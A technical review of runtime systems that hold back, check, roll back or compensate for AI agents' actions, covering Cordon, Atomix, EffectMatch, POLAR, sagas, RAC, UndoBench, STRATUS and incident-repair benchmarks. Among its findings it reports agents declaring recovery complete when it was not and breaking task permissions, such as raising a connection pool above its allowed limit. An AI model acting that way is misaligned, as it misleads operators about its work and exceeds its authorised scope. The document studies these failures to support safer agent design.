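Chen and colleagues ran 45 workflows in a commercial agent product, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. They also wrote adapters that imitate existing defences, such as rules for individual tools, sandboxes and output filters. The adapters stopped 14 violations, missed 26, and detected 5 only after the harm was done. Cordon intercepted all 45 before commit.

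The researchers designed the workflows themselves by combining nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk that span several steps, such as a command that secretly edits a sensitive file. Cordon's rules address the same kinds of risk, so the perfect score shows that the prototype enforces its rules, but not how often it would catch a harmful change its designers had not anticipated. The score of 14 measures the researchers' adapters and may not match commercial products.

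All 45 workflows were harmful, so this test did not measure how often Cordon blocks harmless work. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it (90.0% with and 87.5% without on one set, and 100% both ways on the other).

To test rollback, the researchers scripted five failures and ran 15 trials. After each rollback they checked whether the task could resume.

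| Method | Median rollback time | Median differences left in files | Resume checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset, then clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restore and reset left behind files that Git was not tracking. Cleaning removed those files but did not restore changed file permissions. Cordon's rollback is fast partly because Cordon does much of the work before the failure. The full sequence of failed step, rollback and resume check took longer with Cordon (179 ms) than with Git (100 to 111 ms).

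Cordon shortened the average task by 24.6% to 27.9%, excluding time spent waiting for approval. With that time included, the average rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds (22.7%) under a policy of approving every request and by 21.8% under a mixed policy, but fell by 7.5% under a policy of rejecting risky requests. The agent also used 23.6% to 28.4% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to stopping unsafe runs early, so a team whose tasks are mostly harmless has little reason to expect them.

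### Two other commit rules

Cordon's rule concerns whether a task is allowed. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, concentrate on a different problem, which arises when several agents use the same resources. Their runtime commits a transaction only when no earlier work that might conflict with it can still arrive:

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

R(T) is the set of resources the transaction read or might change, and e(T) is the transaction's place in the overall order. A resource's frontier advances to a number only after every earlier transaction on that resource has finished. Suppose transaction 8 uses a flight and a hotel booking, and transaction 6 is still changing the hotel booking. The hotel's frontier cannot pass 6, so transaction 8 waits. Atomix seals the transaction before checking the frontiers, and any later attempt to add an action aborts the transaction.

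Atomix also holds back less than Cordon. If an agent books a holiday, Atomix makes the flight, hotel and car reservations immediately and returns the real confirmations. It queues only the confirmation e-mail, which is the irreversible step. If the flight booking fails, Atomix discards the e-mail and cancels the other reservations, although the hotel may charge a fee.

Mohammadi and colleagues tried to send 500 messages from transactions that were due to abort. Atomix released none, whereas a system that relied on compensation alone released 400. But when the researchers deliberately misclassified the e-mail tool, Atomix released 300 messages. Waghmare and Sufi found that reviewers often disagree about how reversible a tool is, which makes this a serious weakness.

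*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a runtime that checks the changes an agent's command makes before committing them. The application states in advance the exact set of changes it approves. EffectMatch then runs the command inside an open database transaction and records the actual changes. It commits only if its record is complete and the recorded changes exactly match the approved set.

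For example, suppose an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The command makes that change, but it also sets off a trigger (code that the database runs automatically when a row changes), which adds a notification. The command reports success, but EffectMatch finds the extra change and rolls back both changes.

In 12 business tasks, EffectMatch committed all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs that the researchers had altered to produce wrong results. A simpler system that rolled back only when a tool reported an error committed all 117 of the altered runs. The researchers worked out the approved results themselves from the requests and business rules. In a larger test of 206 tasks, the approved result was the saved result of an earlier correct run, which a team doing a task for the first time would not have.

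The approved result must not come from the agent, because the agent would then be checking its own work. *Mnemosyne* (2026) similarly allows a model only to propose an action, which fixed code then admits or rejects.

| | Cordon | Atomix | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits when | The whole task meets intent, authority and policy | No earlier conflicting work can still arrive | The actual changes equal the approved ones |
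| Where reversible changes wait | In a private copy | Most take effect at once | In an open database transaction, if the system allows one |
| What the team must supply | Policies and descriptions of tools | Each tool's class and the resources it uses | The approved result |

### Stating the recovery path first

SagaLLM and STRATUS are systems that undo an agent's steps after a failure, so they need a way to reverse those steps. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes finding one before the agent acts.

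Someone first lists, for each tool, which other tool reverses its effect and how fully. Before a call runs, POLAR uses this list and the current state of the system to assemble a sequence of undo steps. It gives each step u a score φ(u) from 0 to 1 and scores the whole sequence π by its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over every step u in π

An exact inverse scores the full confidence its author assigned to it. A compensation loses part of its score for whatever it cannot recover, such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible action scores 0. POLAR blocks the call if the undo sequence scores below 0.80. Suppose one undo step scores 0.95 and the other is a cancellation with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3. The second step scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63, so the sequence also scores 0.63 and POLAR blocks the call.

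Kang and colleagues tested blocking every action without a good undo path, using six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four models improved on the airline tasks by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but five of the six did worse on the retail tasks. This kind of blocking also stops many actions that customers want.

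The scores do not measure how much harm POLAR prevented, and Kang and colleagues could not separate the value of the undo path from the effect of blocking more calls. They also describe the path as a hypothesis, because POLAR does not run it. The path could still help responders, who would start with a proposed list of undo steps instead of writing one during the incident.

### Actions that bypass the runtime

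A runtime can hold back only the actions that pass through it, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Cordon either rejects a tool it doesn't support or records that the tool crossed its boundary. If it only records the crossing, it can't guarantee a rollback. By default, Cordon also blocks shell commands from accessing the network. That would probably have stopped the PocketOS agent's deletion request, unless the team had put Railway on the list of permitted hosts.

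EffectMatch does not start if it finds a route to lasting changes that it can neither observe nor block. For PostgreSQL, this means a restricted setup in which the team has registered every relevant table, trigger and function beforehand.

Ordinary access limits may provide much of the protection. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot on a simulated network in which an agent used either a raw shell or an interface that validated each request and rolled back failures. The agent failed all six trials with the shell and passed all six with the interface, at about a tenth of the cost. But it did no damage to other customers' services in either case, because the network already kept customers apart.

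### Tasks that need a real reply

Some work can't be done on a copy or with changes held in a queue. An engineer debugging a cluster of servers, for example, may change a setting and watch whether the service recovers, which requires the change to take effect first. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that production databases and running clusters can't be forked at all. That is wrong for databases that support branches, but a branch still lacks the live traffic that may be causing the fault.

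Atomix avoids part of the problem by letting reversible calls run immediately. When it queues an e-mail, it gives the agent a placeholder acknowledgement that the message is waiting. This works when the agent only needs to know that the message will go out. If the next step depends on a supplier's reply to the e-mail, the team has to commit the e-mail first and treat the rest as a new transaction.

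Lyu and colleagues let most changes take effect at once but require each tool to prepare a way to undo its action before it acts. A tool that deletes a database, for instance, first saves the tables and their rows. Their system delays irreversible calls, such as payments, until all agents earlier in the order have finished. Because other changes take effect at once, customers are exposed to a bad one until someone reverses it.

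### Stale copies and long locks

While an agent works on a copy, other people may change the original. The simplest safeguard is to compare version numbers at commit and stop if they differ. This stops some commits unnecessarily, because many changes to the original don't affect the agent's work.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to publish a data snapshot that has passed validation. If a colleague updates an audit field, the version rises from 17 to 18, but the snapshot is still safe to publish. If a new validation fails, the version also rises to 18, and the snapshot is no longer safe. A version check blocks the agent in both cases, while a condition check, which tests whether the snapshot is still valid when the agent publishes it, blocks the agent only in the second.

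In tests on PostgreSQL with 1,600 harmless changes, the version check blocked 80% of the agent's actions and the condition check blocked none. Both stopped every hazard that the conditions covered. The condition check failed to stop any of the five hazards tested that the conditions left out.

The version number also has to come from the runtime's record. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model had written in its request, unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions, because a model sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

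Checking only the objects an agent writes to can miss a conflict. In a trial by Lyu and colleagues, one agent was replacing a faulty software image on several services while another prepared a canary release of one of them. The second agent built the canary from the faulty image about two seconds before the first agent repaired the original services. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image. Because the agents had written to different objects, merging their changes would have shown no conflict even if each had worked on a separate copy.

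A team could lock everything an agent reads until it finishes, but then other agents may wait for minutes. Lyu and colleagues compared the alternatives on ten pairs of tasks that they had chosen to conflict:

| Method | Speed relative to one agent at a time | Token cost relative to one agent at a time | Problem observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Abort and retry | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts per trial |
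| CoAgent: notify the other agent, which repairs its own plan | 1.4× | 1.15× | Agent misjudged the notice in 5 of 100 trials |

Overhead should be lower when agents rarely conflict. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports an overhead of at most 60% over unprotected runs in its worst workload with real models. One method that aborts and retries had close to zero overhead when nothing aborted.

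Cordon takes its locks when it copies changes into the real workspace, in a fixed order so that two transactions cannot end up waiting for each other. EffectMatch locks the relevant database tables before the command runs and holds the locks until the commit. This works for a short command, but if a team kept the transaction open through a long task, the locks would block the shop's checkout.

### Wrong changes that pass the check

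In the earlier example, an agent put the wrong country code on 500 phone numbers. Cordon would probably have committed these edits, because the agent had permission to make them, no secret left the system, and the runtime could have undone them. Chen and colleagues do not claim that Cordon guarantees correct results, and Atomix leaves checks for correctness to code that the team adds itself.

EffectMatch could catch the error if the approved result contained the right numbers, but a team that already had all 500 would have little need for the agent. It is more practical to use a rule. For cancelled orders, Zhang and colleagues calculated the expected refund and status from business rules, and a team could similarly require each country code to match the customer's address. If the rule is wrong, EffectMatch will commit the wrong result because it matches what was approved.

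Rules are much harder to write for an open-ended request such as "tidy up staging". *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction as committing only if it meets the task's conditions, but someone still has to specify those conditions. A person can review the pending changes instead, and may notice 3,000 deletions more easily than one wrong digit.

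## Compensating for actions that have already taken effect

Some actions, such as booking a flight before choosing a hotel, have to take effect while the rest of the task is unfinished. If a later step fails, someone has to cancel them.

### Sagas

Database researchers met a similar problem with long transactions, which hold on to parts of the database and delay shorter ones. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. The database system guarantees that it will either complete the whole sequence or run compensating transactions to amend the part it completed.

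Call the steps T1 to Tn and their compensations C1 to Cn. If step j fails, the full sequence is

T1, T2, …, T(j−1), C(j−1), …, C2, C1

When step j fails, the system runs the compensations for the earlier steps in reverse order, as in most rollbacks. It skips the compensation for step j itself, on the assumption that a failed step changed nothing.

Suppose an agent sells a software subscription in four steps:

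| Step | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| T1. Create an account | Close the account | A closed account in the records |
| T2. Issue a licence key | Revoke the key | A key that nobody can use again |
| T3. Charge the card | Refund the charge | Both entries on the customer's statement, and perhaps a bank fee |
| T4. E-mail the key to the customer | **No true inverse**, only a second e-mail with a correction | A message the customer may have read |

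If the bank declines the card at T3, the system revokes the key and closes the account. The agent sends the welcome e-mail last because it can't be undone. If the agent sent it before charging the card, a customer whose card was declined would have a welcome message and a key that doesn't work.

Sometimes finishing a saga is a better response to a failure than undoing it. Microsoft uses the term "pivot" for the step after which a saga can only go forward. In the subscription example, the team could make the card charge the pivot. A failure before the charge would trigger the compensations, but if the e-mail failed after it, the system would keep retrying the e-mail rather than refund a customer who still wants the subscription because of a brief fault in the mail server.

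### Sagas whose steps nobody wrote in advance

In an ordinary saga, a developer writes the steps and their compensations before the program runs, while an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, argue that a developer would have to anticipate every path such an agent might take to write its recovery code. Their system lets the agent act and works out the compensations from a log. SagaLLM, an earlier system, has a language model plan the whole task first and then turns the plan into a saga.

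*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses the example of a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. A model proposes itineraries within a $5,000 budget, and the traveller picks one. SagaLLM converts it into five bookings (a flight out, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and a flight home) and pairs each with a matching cancellation. It also records which bookings depend on which. If the train is full, SagaLLM can use these dependencies to decide what to cancel, then replan only the affected part of the trip.

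SagaLLM keeps these records outside the model because models lose track of what has already happened. In March 2025, Chang and Geng asked four models to schedule car journeys for wedding guests, then told them of a traffic accident at 1:00 p.m. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had a driver leaving for the airport at 1:05, although the original schedule had the same driver arriving there at 12:40. An agent that made this mistake with bookings could not identify which ones to cancel. The tests used models that are now old and asked only for schedules, so the results support keeping a log but do not show that the compensations work.

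RAC puts an interceptor between the agent and its tools and handles a failure as follows:

1. The interceptor logs each call as pending before it runs, and as completed or failed afterwards.
2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC waits and retries. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model to find another tool for the job.
3. If both attempts fail, RAC uses the log to work out which calls depended on which, and sorts them so that it undoes the dependent calls first.
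4. For each call, it finds the compensating tool and takes the inputs from the log. For example, it passes the confirmation number from `book_flight` to `cancel_flight`.
5. It tells the agent what it has undone, so that the agent does not go on to charge a fee for a change that RAC has reversed.

A developer can list in the agent's settings which tool compensates for which. The maker of a tool can also name its compensation in the tool's description, using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If neither has done so, RAC asks a language model to find the pair. The rollback then follows fixed code, but the pair it uses may be a guess. RAC also undoes the entire task, so an agent that fails at its twentieth step loses the first nineteen too.

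### How well RAC worked

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an ordinary agent, which they tested with and without instructions on how to recover. They ran each problem three times, mostly using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

RAC succeeded in 97%, 100% and 99% of simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, respectively. SagaLLM did about as well (97%, 98% and 100%), and the ordinary agent did worse (82%, 90% and 45%). Declining a task also counted as success if the agent left no side effects. In telecoms, RAC completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM only 2%, though RAC used more tokens (176,000 compared with 100,000).

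The next five problems were planning tasks whose descriptions listed what might go wrong. The ordinary agent solved all of them in every run, often with fewer tokens than RAC. SagaLLM used far more tokens and time. On one problem it used 250,000 tokens and took 646 seconds, compared with 10,000 tokens and 15 seconds for RAC. For another problem, Perera and colleagues report RAC's score as three out of three in one place and one out of three elsewhere.

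They then wrote three tasks with failures that the descriptions did not mention and repeated them with a stronger model, GPT-5.4. The table gives the number of successes in three runs.

| Task | Model | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that break down briefly | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
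| Schedule jobs on machines that break down for good | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Book three flights, of which the third always fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flight task is the hardest test of compensation because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. RAC did this in two of three runs with the weaker model and in none with the stronger one. The results for the weaker model list 15 compensations, although two would have been enough. Three runs are too few to show that RAC can reliably undo several steps. Its advantage is clearer on the machine tasks.

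SagaLLM handled unexpected failures poorly because each one could trigger a new round of planning. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on one of the machine tasks, it planned ten times, made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens before giving up. They also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, so the comparison may understate how well the original design works.

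### When no compensation is known

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a command that prints text. No "unprint" command exists, and if RAC raised an error every time it couldn't find a compensation, it would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

But this assumption fails for the most harmful actions. A tool can lack a compensation because it does nothing lasting or because nobody can reverse what it does. If an agent posted customers' addresses on a public page, RAC would treat the post like a printed line and could report a complete rollback while the addresses were still online.

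Other designs make the opposite assumption. Waghmare and Sufi's scale puts any call the software does not recognise in the most severe class, and POLAR blocks actions that have no good undo path, so both interrupt more work. Perera and colleagues suggest letting users set the rule, or using a model to determine whether a tool has side effects, but have not tried either. A team using RAC could instead require every tool's description to name a compensation or state that the tool needs none. RAC's rollback report could then list calls to any tool whose description does neither, so that a person can check them.

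### Lost acknowledgments

A saga depends on knowing whether each step took effect, and an agent can't always tell. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment company charges the card, but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The agent sees a timeout, assumes the payment failed and sends the request again, so the customer is charged $2,400 in total.

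The agent would have seen the same timeout if its first request had never arrived. In that case, retrying would have been right, and giving up would have let the subscription lapse. RAC could also mistakenly retry a request that had already arrived, since it begins by retrying errors that look temporary.

Some operations are safe to repeat. Setting a timeout to 30 seconds twice has the same effect as setting it once, a property called idempotency. Charging a card is not idempotent, but an idempotency key can make it so. The agent's software attaches the key, an identifier, to the request and reuses it for every retry. The payment company stores the key with the result of the charge. If another request arrives with the same key, the company returns the stored result instead of charging the card again.

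This works only if the server checks the key. A server that ignores it treats the retry as a new order, so a team can't get this protection by changing its own agent. A poorly chosen key can also block a purchase the customer wants. Sah and colleagues calculated each key from the task, the tool's name and its arguments. If a customer wanted two identical subscriptions in one task, the second purchase would get the same key as the first, and the server would discard it.

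### Measuring recovery with UndoBench

UndoBench uses simulated business tasks to test how agents cope with faults such as lost replies. Sah and colleagues ran every test as a pair with the same starting conditions. One run had no fault, and in the other the simulator made the requested change but then dropped the reply. A fault run counted as a success only if the agent reached the goal with no missing or duplicate effects.

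If a model can't do a task at all, its failure after a fault is no evidence about its ability to recover. Sah and colleagues therefore calculated a conditional recovery rate:

conditional recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeeded ÷ pairs in which the run without a fault succeeded

The main study tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, on 12 tasks. It used two ways of building the agent and three recovery methods, and repeated each combination 20 times. This produced 2,880 pairs of runs, each with one run without a fault and one with it. The agents succeeded without the fault in 2,406 pairs (83.54%). In 1,124 of those 2,406, they also succeeded with the fault, a conditional recovery rate of 46.72%.

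| Recovery method | Conditional recovery rate | Trials with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retry up to three times | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Keep a local journal of changes | 43.89% | 51.67% |

The journal did little better than plain retrying because it recorded only what the agent had sent, so the agent still could not tell whether the change had gone through. Sah and colleagues adapted the journal from their own system, EvoUndo, but removed the ability to query the remote service or run compensations, so the result does not test the full system.

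Idempotency keys raised the recovery rate by 10.72 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 24.23 points, so the study did not establish this advantage statistically. The interval is wide because the study had only 12 separate tasks, and repeating each one 20 times did not add variety.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. Only three of the 12 simulated services checked the keys, and on those three the agents recovered every time. On the subscription renewal, the rate rose from 40% to 100%. Another three prevented duplicates in other ways. For example, the version-control task could not create the same release tag twice. The other six had no protection and accounted for all 436 trials that produced duplicates despite a key.

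### Newer models and better servers

Sah and colleagues repeated the study with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Without a fault, these succeeded in 80.69% and 77.71% of trials, close to the small models. With plain retrying, their conditional recovery rates were 21.08% and 21.89%, about half the small models' 42.77%. They produced duplicates in 65.62% and 51.25% of trials. Keys again helped, by an average of 11.73 points, but the difference again fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0528).

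Changing the servers made far more difference than changing the models. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services check the keys, the commercial models recovered in 741 of 762 pairs (97.24%) and produced no duplicates in 960 trials. In 17 of the 21 failures, the model's service returned an error before the agent had called any tool. In the other four, the server correctly blocked the duplicate, but the model then produced an unusable request for the next step.

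A team that depends on another company's service can't add this check itself, but it can have the agent look for the change before retrying, for instance by searching the payment company's records for the renewal. Sah and colleagues added this method after the main study and tried it with the small models. The method recovered in every pair on the 11 tasks that the models could do. In seven of those tasks, however, the agent had no way to check, so it stopped. Stopping was always right in this test because the change had always taken effect. If the original request had been lost, stopping would have left the customer without a renewal.

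### Faults at other moments

Sah and colleagues also compared how the commercial models recovered from faults at three points in a change, using the four tasks where they could simulate a change that stopped halfway. The table gives the conditional recovery rates.

| Recovery method | Before the change | Halfway through | After the change, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
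| Retry with an idempotency key | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
| Keep a local journal | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check before retrying | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

If a failure happens before the change is made, the method hardly matters because there is nothing to duplicate. If it happens halfway through, giving each call its own key does not help, because the agent has to repair a partly finished operation and can't do that by repeating a call.

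When a task was interrupted halfway, checking what had already been done before continuing worked on only one of the four tasks, a switch of traffic to new servers. The agent could see that the new servers already existed, so it skipped that step and moved the traffic. On the version-control task, the interrupted command had left behind a lock file that blocked every later attempt, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it. On a storage task, the agent could not see the partly uploaded file, so it uploaded the file again. An agent therefore needs to be able to see the unfinished state and to have a tool that can repair it.

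All these services were simulated, and each run had only one fault. Sah and colleagues also define a type of fault that occurs while a compensation is running, but they did not test it.

### Compensations that fail or collide

A compensation can fail like any other action. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting business systems, gives the example of a bank that credits the wrong account and can't simply take the money back if the account holder has already withdrawn it. In *Compensations in Workflows*, a set of notes on interviews with practitioners, one interviewee describes failed compensations that need compensations of their own. The chain can end with an error code in a database and a problem that someone has to fix by hand.

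Microsoft advises teams to record the progress of each compensation so that the system can resume from the step that failed. Each step should be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, because the system may run it more than once. If the shop refunds the $1,200 but loses the bank's reply, it could refund the money twice by retrying without a key that identifies the repeated request. When only a person can repair the fault, the system should send an alert that explains in detail what went wrong.

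RAC stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error. In the subscription example, if the licence service is down when RAC tries to revoke the key, the key stays active and RAC leaves the account open. That may be safer than closing an account that still has a working key, but someone has to read the report and complete the remaining compensations.

A compensation can also succeed but damage someone else's work. A saga's steps commit one at a time, so other agents can see and use the results before the saga finishes. Suppose one agent creates an account, and a second agent moves a customer's existing licence into it. The first agent then fails to charge a card, and its compensation closes the account, which cuts off the licence the customer had paid for. RAC keeps a separate log for each agent, so the first agent's log would probably not show the second agent's change.

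*Pattern*, a guide to sagas for developers, warns that sagas lack the isolation of an ordinary database transaction, so developers usually have to add safeguards. In this case, the first agent could mark the account as provisional until the charge goes through, and the other agents could refuse to use provisional accounts. The compensation could also check whether anyone else has changed the account and, if so, leave the account open and alert a person.

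## Using AI agents to carry out the recovery

The main reason to have another agent respond is speed. An agent that is still making changes keeps adding to the repair work, so a program that can stop it in 20 seconds will leave far less to review than an engineer who needs ten minutes to log in and find the fault. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the broader reason that large clouds fail so often, with or without agents, that human engineers can hardly keep up.

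A recovery agent's speed doesn't help when a single request does all the damage, as at PocketOS. The recovery agent also needs write access to systems that are already failing, and it may misunderstand them as badly as the first agent did. If it restores the wrong snapshot, the team has to separate two sets of harmful changes. Chen, Pan and colleagues regard the risk of making things worse as the main barrier to letting agents manage live systems. Their system, STRATUS, tries a repair, measures the result, and undoes the repair if it made the service worse.

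### How STRATUS tries a repair

STRATUS maintains services that run on Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing clusters of servers. It divides the work among four agents. A detection agent watches for failures and a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, and both have read-only access. A mitigation agent plans and carries out the repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, determines which agent runs next.

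To compare the system before and after a repair, STRATUS needs a measure of how bad things are. It defines the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about matters such as uptime), and |L| the number of unhealthy servers. The weights are positive numbers. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, a system with six alerts, three broken agreements and one unhealthy server has a severity of 6 + 6 + 3 = 15. A complete outage has infinite severity.

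Each attempted repair is a transaction of at most 20 commands:

1. **Checkpoint.** The mitigation agent records the current state, s_pre.
2. **Execute.** It runs its commands in order, which leaves the system in state s_post.
3. **Commit or abort.** It keeps the changes if the system is still running and μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre). Otherwise the undo agent restores s_pre, and the mitigation agent can try another plan.

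The undo agent works through a stack, a list it processes from newest entry to oldest. Each entry holds a command and the earlier state of whatever the command changed. If the mitigation agent deletes a running copy of a program and then edits a service's settings twice, the undo agent reverses the second edit, then the first, and finally the deletion. Kubernetes makes this easier because it continually adjusts the system to match a written description, so restoring the old description is often enough.

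STRATUS blocks commands that it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also blocks commands that wait for someone to type a reply. With GPT-4o, 10.5% of the agents' commands would otherwise have made the system hang.

### The no-regression guarantee

Chen, Pan and colleagues offer a guarantee they call transactional no-regression, under which the severity visible between transactions never rises above what it was when STRATUS detected the failure.

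The proof goes step by step through the visible states. In the first, severity equals b. Now take any later visible state s with μ(s) ≤ b, and consider what can happen next:

- If an agent only reads, the state stays the same, so severity is still at most b.
- If a transaction commits, the commit rule ensures that μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s) ≤ b.
- If a transaction aborts, the undo agent restores s, so severity is again at most b.

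Severity therefore never exceeds b in any visible state.

Suppose a service has a severity of 15, and the mitigation agent tries to fix it by installing a new software image. The agent stops the service, selects an image that turns out to be faulty, and starts three copies. Severity rises to 24 and then to 30. Since 30 is greater than 15, the transaction aborts and the undo agent brings severity back to 15. With a good image, the agent could commit even though the service was briefly worse:

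| Repair | Severity during the transaction | Decision | Severity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move programs off a faulty server | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commit | 12 → 9 |
| Install a good image | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commit | 15 → 11 |
| Install a bad image | 15 → 24 → 30 | Abort | 15 → 15 |

The proof needs only two of the guarantee's three assumptions. The commit step requires that only one writer change the service at a time. If someone else changed it during the transaction, the agent could be wrongly credited with their repair, or could undo that repair along with its own changes. The abort step requires the undo to be exact. If the undo agent left the service at 17 instead of 15, the guarantee would fail.

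The proof does not depend on the 20-command limit and would also hold for a limit of 500. The limit reduces how long a bad repair can run before STRATUS evaluates it. Chen, Pan and colleagues chose 20 after finding that success rates levelled off at about 15 steps.

The guarantee also has limits. Customers experience the severity levels of 24 and 30, even though the other agents never see them. The proof assumes that nothing changes while the agents are only reading, but in a live system the original fault may spread in the meantime. Severity also includes only what the formula counts, so if a repair corrupted customer records without raising an alert, severity would stay at 15 and STRATUS would commit the change.

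Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changes to data inside applications and effects on outside systems are difficult to undo exactly. STRATUS's lock also covers only its own agents, so a team would still have to stop the agent that caused the damage before using STRATUS to repair it.

### What undo added in the tests

AIOpsLab and ITBench are benchmarks that inject faults into a live test system and ask an agent to fix them. Chen, Pan and colleagues ran STRATUS on the repair problems in both, using GPT-4o, and then removed parts of its recovery method:

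| Version | AIOpsLab problems solved | ITBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 9 of 18 (50.0%) |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 9 of 18 (50.0%) |
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 2 of 18 (11.1%) |

The best competing agents solved 46.2% of the AIOpsLab problems and 9.2% of the ITBench ones. STRATUS was slower, averaging 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab problem compared with 3.7 minutes for the best competitor, partly because it kept retrying.

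On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt. On ITBench, undo made no difference to the score, because in eight problems the injected fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected programs. A restart would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk. The ITBench score also depended mainly on whether the alerts had cleared, so it could leave out side effects that an undo would have removed.

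These scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other two models in the study, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, each solved only 3 of the 13 AIOpsLab problems. The comparison between runs with and without undo is more useful, although it covers only 13 problems and a stronger model might need fewer retries.

### How newer operations agents perform

Newer models do better on problems from the older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), who include several of STRATUS's creators, tested agents on 90 problems in *SREGym*. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS fixed 83.3% of the 34 problems taken from those two benchmarks and 78.5% of all 90.

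STRATUS's success rate fell to 61.1% when the researchers added minor disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashed and restarted by itself. Agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, including hardware faults and faults that reinforced each other, STRATUS fixed 59.0% without disturbances and 30.8% with them. Claude Code, using the same model, fixed 75.6% of all problems without disturbances and 76.3% with them.

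Agents often repaired a fault they had misdiagnosed. Depending on the agent and conditions, they succeeded in 22% to 62% of runs where their diagnosis was wrong, compared with 68% to 89% where it was right. Some applied a standard fix that suited the symptom, while others noticed that the fault remained and tried something else. This gives some support to mitigating before diagnosing, provided the team can undo wrong guesses.

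*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the company Abundant AI, sets a stricter standard for what counts as a repair. The service must work under continuing traffic after the agent has finished. The repair must also survive a restart or a repeat of the event that triggered the fault, leave protected data intact, and stay within the task's permissions. Across 20 tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, averaged over different levels of reasoning effort. The best single configuration passed 64.3%.

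Agents often found the right action more easily than they completed the recovery. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. They carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 trials but still failed 672 of them. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog of jobs was still clearing or duplicate records remained. In most of the rest, the agent broke a safety rule, often by changing something again after fixing it. For instance, some agents repaired a pool of database connections and then raised its size above the permitted limit.

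More reasoning improved the results only slightly. Among eight models with the same five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per trial more than doubled. A team would probably gain more by removing the agent's write access once the fix is in place and having separate software monitor the service.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares agents' repairs by similar standards. The people judging the repairs are told to consider whether the agent dealt with all the harm, avoided unnecessary changes, and prevented the same harm from recurring.

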